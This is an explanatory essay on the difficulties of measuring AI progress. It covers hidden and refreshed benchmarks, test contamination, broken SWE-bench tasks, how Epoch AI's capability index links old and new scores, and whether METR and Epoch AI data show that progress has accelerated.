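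A participant with several accounts can still collect more information. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) estimates the number of test questions needed to keep the error below ε as roughly proportional to

M / ε³

where M is the number of accounts. Ten accounts require about ten times as many questions, and halving the permitted error requires about eight times as many.

Recht and colleagues suggest that researchers may have been unintentionally following something like the Ladder, which would help explain why years of testing on ImageNet led to so little overfitting to its test set. Researchers usually build on a new method only if it clearly beats the old one, so small lucky gains have less influence. Another possible explanation is that the classifiers were too similar to overfit in very different ways.

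Hidden sets have a more direct weakness when they are used to test commercial models, because the developer's servers receive the questions. ARC Prize lists 12 semi-private results for GPT-6 Astra alone, covering six levels of reasoning effort on two setups. Its testing policy forbids developers to retain the data and says they should not use its evaluations to improve their models, but ARC Prize accepts that some leakage is possible over time. Zhang and colleagues faced the same risk with GSM1k and kept a few extra problems in reserve in case the main set leaked.

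### Who gets to see the questions?

Someone has to know what is in a hidden test, and that person may have ties to the companies whose models it measures. AILuminate's many co-authors include staff from NVIDIA, Meta and Google DeepMind, and AI companies help fund ARC Prize. Even without the answers, a developer that saw the questions would have an advantage over rivals that hadn't, because it would know what to train for.

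ARC Prize's rules are a reasonable model for handling this. Sponsors get no access to hidden tasks and no say over when results appear, and the foundation publishes its donors' names. Staff and board members with a personal interest in a company take no part in decisions about its results. Three outside academics review the methods, but not every result. The public still has to trust that everyone follows the rules, just as it has to trust OpenAI when the company measures loss on its own private code.

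Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. OpenAI could find the faulty checks in SWE-bench Verified because the problems were public. Its complaint about the ARC-AGI-3 setup also relied on public games, which its staff could run with different settings to compare the results. Errors in new questions are common. When Zhang and colleagues had a second person solve each of their 2,108 draft problems, about a third failed the check. A hidden test written less carefully could keep such errors for years.

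Outsiders cannot tell whether ARC-AGI-3's hidden games are harder than its public ones. The launch paper describes the public games as easier, but ARC Prize's later testing policy describes them as harder. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. A higher public score is expected if the public games are easier, but if they are harder, the model may have had some preparation for them. ARC Prize watches the gap between the two scores for signs of leakage, but only people with access to both sets can judge what the gap should be.

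As a compromise, the GSM1k paper promised to publish the problems in June 2025, or earlier if three independently developed open models reached 95%. Publishing the problems lets outsiders check old results, but it also ends the set's use as a hidden test, so anyone who wants to continue the series must write new questions.

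## What can refreshed test sets fix, and how are old and new scores linked?

A refreshed test set limits the damage from leaked answers, because testers replace the questions before many models have trained on them. But scores from before and after a replacement aren't directly comparable, since a model that scores 60% on last year's questions may differ considerably in ability from one that scores 60% on this year's. Researchers can link the two sets by testing the same models on both, but the link will be wrong if developers prepared those models better for one set than the other.

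### Where new questions come from

LiveCodeBench, released in 2024, collects programming problems from the contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces and records when each one was published. Testers can then compare a model's score on problems published after its training data ends with its score on older ones. DeepSeek's coding models, released in November 2023, did much worse on LeetCode problems published since September 2023 than on earlier ones. The drop appeared mainly on LeetCode, which suggests that older LeetCode problems were in the training data.

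The size of such a drop does not measure the leak directly, because newer problems may also be harder. A model that had seen neither group of problems can help to separate the two:

effect of the leak = drop for the exposed model − drop for the unexposed model

If the exposed model falls from 60% to 35% and the unexposed one falls from 50% to 42%, the newer problems account for about 8 points of the exposed model's 25-point drop, and the leak accounts for the other 17.

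LiveBench covers more subjects, including mathematics, reasoning and data analysis. Its questions are based on recent competitions, research papers, news articles and datasets, and each has a definite answer. Its developers planned to replace about a sixth of the questions each month, so that the whole test would change every six months, and to add harder tasks as models improved.

SWE-rebench, from the cloud company Nebius, is a refreshed test set for software repair. A program searches public projects for recently fixed bugs and turns them into tasks, and the leaderboard flags results on tasks older than the model. Nebius compared models' scores on SWE-rebench and SWE-bench Verified and concluded that contamination might have inflated some of the SWE-bench Verified scores.

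### SWE-bench Verified and its replacement

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other developers to do the same. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI asked in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) whether the remaining failures came from the models or the test.

Much of the fault lay with the test. The audit described earlier covered 138 of the 500 problems. In 35.5% of those, the checks required details that a correct repair did not need, such as a particular function name. In another 18.8%, they tested for features that the problem description did not mention.

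Even so, GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the checks required an "edit_only" parameter, and the model's written reasoning included the fact that this parameter had appeared in about version 4.1 of the software. Knowledge of the real project's history let the model pass a check that a skilled programmer would probably have failed. Those 31 problems account for 6.2 percentage points of the score, slightly more than the total rise over the previous six months. Earlier models may have solved some of them too, so the 31 problems do not necessarily explain that rise, but an effect of this size makes a six-point gain impossible to interpret.

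OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, with longer and more realistic tasks. Over eight months, the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of this benchmark as well. A mostly automated review flagged 27.4% of the tasks as broken, and a panel of software engineers judged 34.1% broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

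Some broken tasks are too easy because their checks accept an incomplete repair. In 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, this was the fault the engineers cited most often. The other broken tasks, roughly 25% of the benchmark, had checks or instructions that should have made them very difficult to pass fairly. A model that failed all of those could have scored at most about 75%, but the best model scored above 80%, so it must have passed some of them, whether by luck, by following common programming conventions or by remembering the original fix.

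A new benchmark can therefore go from difficult to nearly useless in less than a year, and people may notice its faults only once scores are high. OpenAI now favours tasks that experienced programmers write specially for testing. These cost more than tasks collected from old projects, so it is harder to replace them often.

### What new questions stop measuring

Fresh questions keep a test useful for comparing current models, but they can stop it from measuring progress. If models improve by 10 points on a fixed set of questions, but this year's questions are 10 points harder than last year's, the published scores stay flat. The same thing can happen when testers deliberately add harder tasks to keep scores below the maximum, as LiveBench does.

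New questions also follow people's current interests. Contest organisers write problems for today's contestants, and SWE-rebench can only use bugs that programmers have recently fixed. If programmers abandon a language or a type of software, tasks involving it will gradually disappear from the test. If developers also neglect those tasks, a model could lose the ability to do them without any effect on its score.

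School examiners often link scores from old and new exams by repeating a few old questions in each new exam. If pupils do better on the repeated questions, examiners can attribute part of the change in scores to the pupils rather than the exam. For language models, the repeated questions would have to stay hidden for years, which brings all the difficulties of hidden test sets. Most researchers who link AI benchmarks instead look for models with scores on both the old and the new test.

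### Linking through shared models

Epoch AI's capability index uses a method from educational testing called item response theory. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The predicted score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability (C) equals the benchmark's difficulty (D) scores 50%. Its score approaches 100% as C rises above D and 0% as C falls below D. The slope determines how quickly the score changes, and it is low for a benchmark that mixes very easy and very hard questions.

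Epoch AI fitted this equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, excluding models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. About four-fifths of the 6,802 possible pairings of model and benchmark had no score. Fitting the equation means searching for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that bring predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones.

Many sets of values would fit equally well. For example, adding 1 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI therefore fixed the difficulty of one benchmark, a test of common sense called WinoGrande, at 0 and its slope at 1. The published index uses a more convenient scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

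A small example with invented scores shows how the link works. The old benchmark has a difficulty of 0, and its slope is 1.

| Model | Old benchmark | New benchmark | Estimated capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 model | 50% | – | 0 |
| First 2024 model | 73% | 27% | 1 |
| Second 2024 model | 88% | 50% | 2 |
| 2025 model | – | 73% | 3 |

The old benchmark gives the first three capabilities. The second 2024 model has a capability of 2 and scores 50% on the new benchmark, so the new benchmark's difficulty must be 2. The other 2024 model is one unit less capable and scores 27%, which gives a slope of 1. A score of 73% on the new benchmark then means a capability of 3. The researcher can conclude that models improved by 3 units between 2023 and 2025, although no test was used in both years.

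Suppose instead that developers had trained the two 2024 models for the old benchmark, which raised their results there by one unit and had no effect elsewhere. Their general capabilities are really 0 and 1. The table looks the same, but the new benchmark's true difficulty is 1, and the 2025 model's true capability is 2. The link therefore overstates a gain of 2 units as a gain of 3.

Preparation for the new benchmark alone has the opposite effect. It makes the new test look easier than it is, so a 2025 model without the same practice gets too low an estimate. If its developers do give it the same practice, the two errors cancel. In general, when the slopes are equal,

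measured gain = true gain + rise in preparation on the old test + rise in preparation on the new test

The rise on the old test is the difference in preparation between the earliest model and the linking models, and the rise on the new test is the difference in preparation between the linking models and the latest model.

In a long chain of benchmarks, each link can add another upward error, because a benchmark usually appears before anyone has prepared for it and developers prepare more as it becomes popular. If every benchmark adds 4 false points over a useful life of two years, measured progress is overstated by 2 points a year. If benchmarks start to wear out in one year instead of two, the error rises to 4 points a year, and the chart shows an acceleration that did not happen.

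Epoch AI's index has far more connections than this example, so one badly prepared model would have little effect on its estimates. But the errors do not cancel if most developers prepare for the same tests at the same time. Epoch AI also thinks the index probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because nearly all models still score close to zero on them, where the curve is almost flat. A model that suddenly does well on such a benchmark may get too high an estimate until more results arrive.

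Epoch AI has since switched the index to a Bayesian model. Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that the new version gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty. This change should help with missing scores, but a wider uncertainty interval does not correct an error that most of the linking models share.

### Running old models again

Testers can avoid having to link old and new scores by giving the old models the new test. This is more direct, and it can show how much a trend depends on the choice of tasks. METR did this in January 2026, when it added tasks to the set behind its time-horizon measure and recalculated the results. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11% (METR, 2026).

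None of those models had changed, but the older ones now had lower estimated time horizons and the newer ones had higher ones. This made the trend since 2024 steeper. The time horizon's doubling time fell from 109 days to 89, which raised the yearly increase from 10-fold to 17-fold. METR thinks the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty and so reflect a slightly different trend.

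The choice of tasks seems to affect the trend more than some other parts of the analysis do. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied how METR estimates the time people need for each task. Doubling times changed by less than 10%, but the time horizons themselves were less stable. For instance, counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. An error that affects all models alike mostly cancels out of the trend, whereas the new tasks moved the estimates for old and new models in opposite directions.

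Even on a perfectly fixed set of tasks, equal increases in time horizon may not reflect equal increases in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 software tasks. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, but rose steadily outside that range. Extending a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If models improve at a constant pace, their time horizons will rise quickly between 2 and 30 minutes and more slowly after that.

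Old models also become harder to test fairly. Companies withdraw them, and many would score zero on tasks hard enough to challenge current models. Those that score above zero may lack practice with the new format, as the older models did in the experiments on equal preparation.

### Has progress sped up?

Claims that AI progress has accelerated depend on these methods. Epoch AI estimates that the best score on its index has risen about 90% faster since April 2024. METR's time horizon shows a 40% acceleration, which Epoch AI dates to October 2024.

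The uncertainty in the old scores is large, but probably not large enough to explain the 2024 acceleration on its own. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-4 has a score of 125.8, with an interval from 114.6 to 132.7. Scores rose about 4 points in 15 months from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (3 points a year), then 20 points in under 14 months from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 (nearly 18 a year). If GPT-4's true score were at the bottom of its interval, the earlier pace would have been about 12 points a year, still well below the later one. This comparison exaggerates the change because it uses only three models and GPT-4 was far ahead of most others when it came out, but it still suggests that the pace did change.

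In an April 2026 report, Epoch AI tested how well eight kinds of curve predicted later results. On the three measures where progress sped up, the best predictions came from a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models. Epoch AI describes a single jump when reasoning models arrived, followed by a trend two to three times as steep. The conclusion held under four ways of preparing the data, which varied the models and dates included but kept the same benchmarks.

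METR has reported a further acceleration at Anthropic. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company between August and October 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says they used Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index to compare progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025. The earlier period is roughly the one Epoch AI had already found to be fast.

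| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR suggested two explanations for the gap between Anthropic's acceleration (1.9) and the industry's (1.4). Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. If the recent pace is the same in both calculations, adding the other developers makes the earlier pace about a third faster.

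It is also uncertain whether the change was a single jump, a steeper trend, or both. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump, at Claude Mythos, with no lasting change of pace. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems.) Including unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made a jump alone a poor fit. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the chart and found that a jump followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep fit the data quite well. The distinction matters for forecasts because a jump adds a fixed amount to later scores, while a steeper trend adds more every year.

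*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and that METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current effect. Readers cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as a note in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains. METR also found that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

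Epoch AI's public index suggests a smaller change. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, above the earlier trend for reasoning models. Gemini 3 Pro had scored 154 about a year before. That 20-point gain is only slightly more than the 18 points a year gained between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Epoch AI has changed its method in the meantime, and two models are a poor basis for a trend, but the comparison fits the lower end of METR's range better than it fits METR's main estimate.

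### Why measurement is getting harder

The available tests are also becoming too easy for the best models. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, describes Claude Opus 4.6's results on METR's software tasks in early 2026. The model's estimated time horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. It had nearly saturated the task set. The set had few very long tasks, and METR had often guessed how long people would need for them instead of timing anyone.

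Targeted effort can have a large effect when few tasks decide the result. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks in one important range of task lengths, mostly on cybersecurity and on training AI models. OpenAI had openly aimed its coding models at both skills. The essay argues that the chart measures work developers were already concentrating on, so the trend may not hold for other work. It does not accuse them of training for the chart.

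METR published new results on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities needed for AI research are improving quickly and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America, METR added more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. Models did worse on tasks that called for judgement, including one where they graded philosophical arguments less well than people did.

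Longer tasks give strong models room to improve, but timing human workers on them is expensive. Open-ended tasks cover work where reinforcement learning has been used less, but people have to judge the results, and the judges' standards may change from year to year. Adding either kind of task makes the test more relevant to current models but makes comparisons with 2023 less exact.

### How much could a changing mix of benchmarks explain?

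An index can speed up without faster progress in any subject if its mix of subjects changes. Suppose models gain 30 points a year in programming and 10 in everything else. An index that gives the two equal weight rises by 20 points a year. If new benchmarks bring programming up to 80% of the weight, the index rises by 26 points a year, 1.3 times as fast.

If an index starts with equal weights, switching it entirely to programming would make it rise only 1.5 times as fast. For that switch to make it rise 1.4 times as fast, programming would have to be improving about 2.3 times as fast as the rest, which is quite believable. For 1.9 times, programming would have to be improving 19 times as fast. A real index is not a simple average of two subjects, but the calculation suggests that a changing mix could produce METR's lower estimates much more easily than its main one.

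Benchmark preparation could add to the effect. dprkay puts the recent trend in Anthropic's index at 29 points a year. If progress sped up by a factor of 1.9, the earlier pace was about 15 points a year, which leaves 14 extra points a year to explain. That equals the gap between GPT-4o and o1 in Epoch AI's data. If the factor was 1.4, the extra is about 8 points a year. Preparation would have to be growing very quickly to add 14 points every year, though it might account for a good part of 8.

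The 2024 acceleration is harder to explain as an effect of linking because METR's time horizon, which does not rely on linking separate benchmarks, also grew faster. Epoch AI's mathematics index sped up too. It links several tests, but a shift between mathematics and other subjects cannot have contributed to its acceleration. However, both measures cover work that developers were deliberately trying to improve, and progress on WeirdML did not speed up.

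A direct check would be to recalculate each trend with one benchmark removed at a time, and again with only the benchmarks used throughout the period. If the acceleration remained, a changing mix of benchmarks could not be the main cause. METR's range for Anthropic runs from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and at the lower end there is hardly any acceleration to explain.
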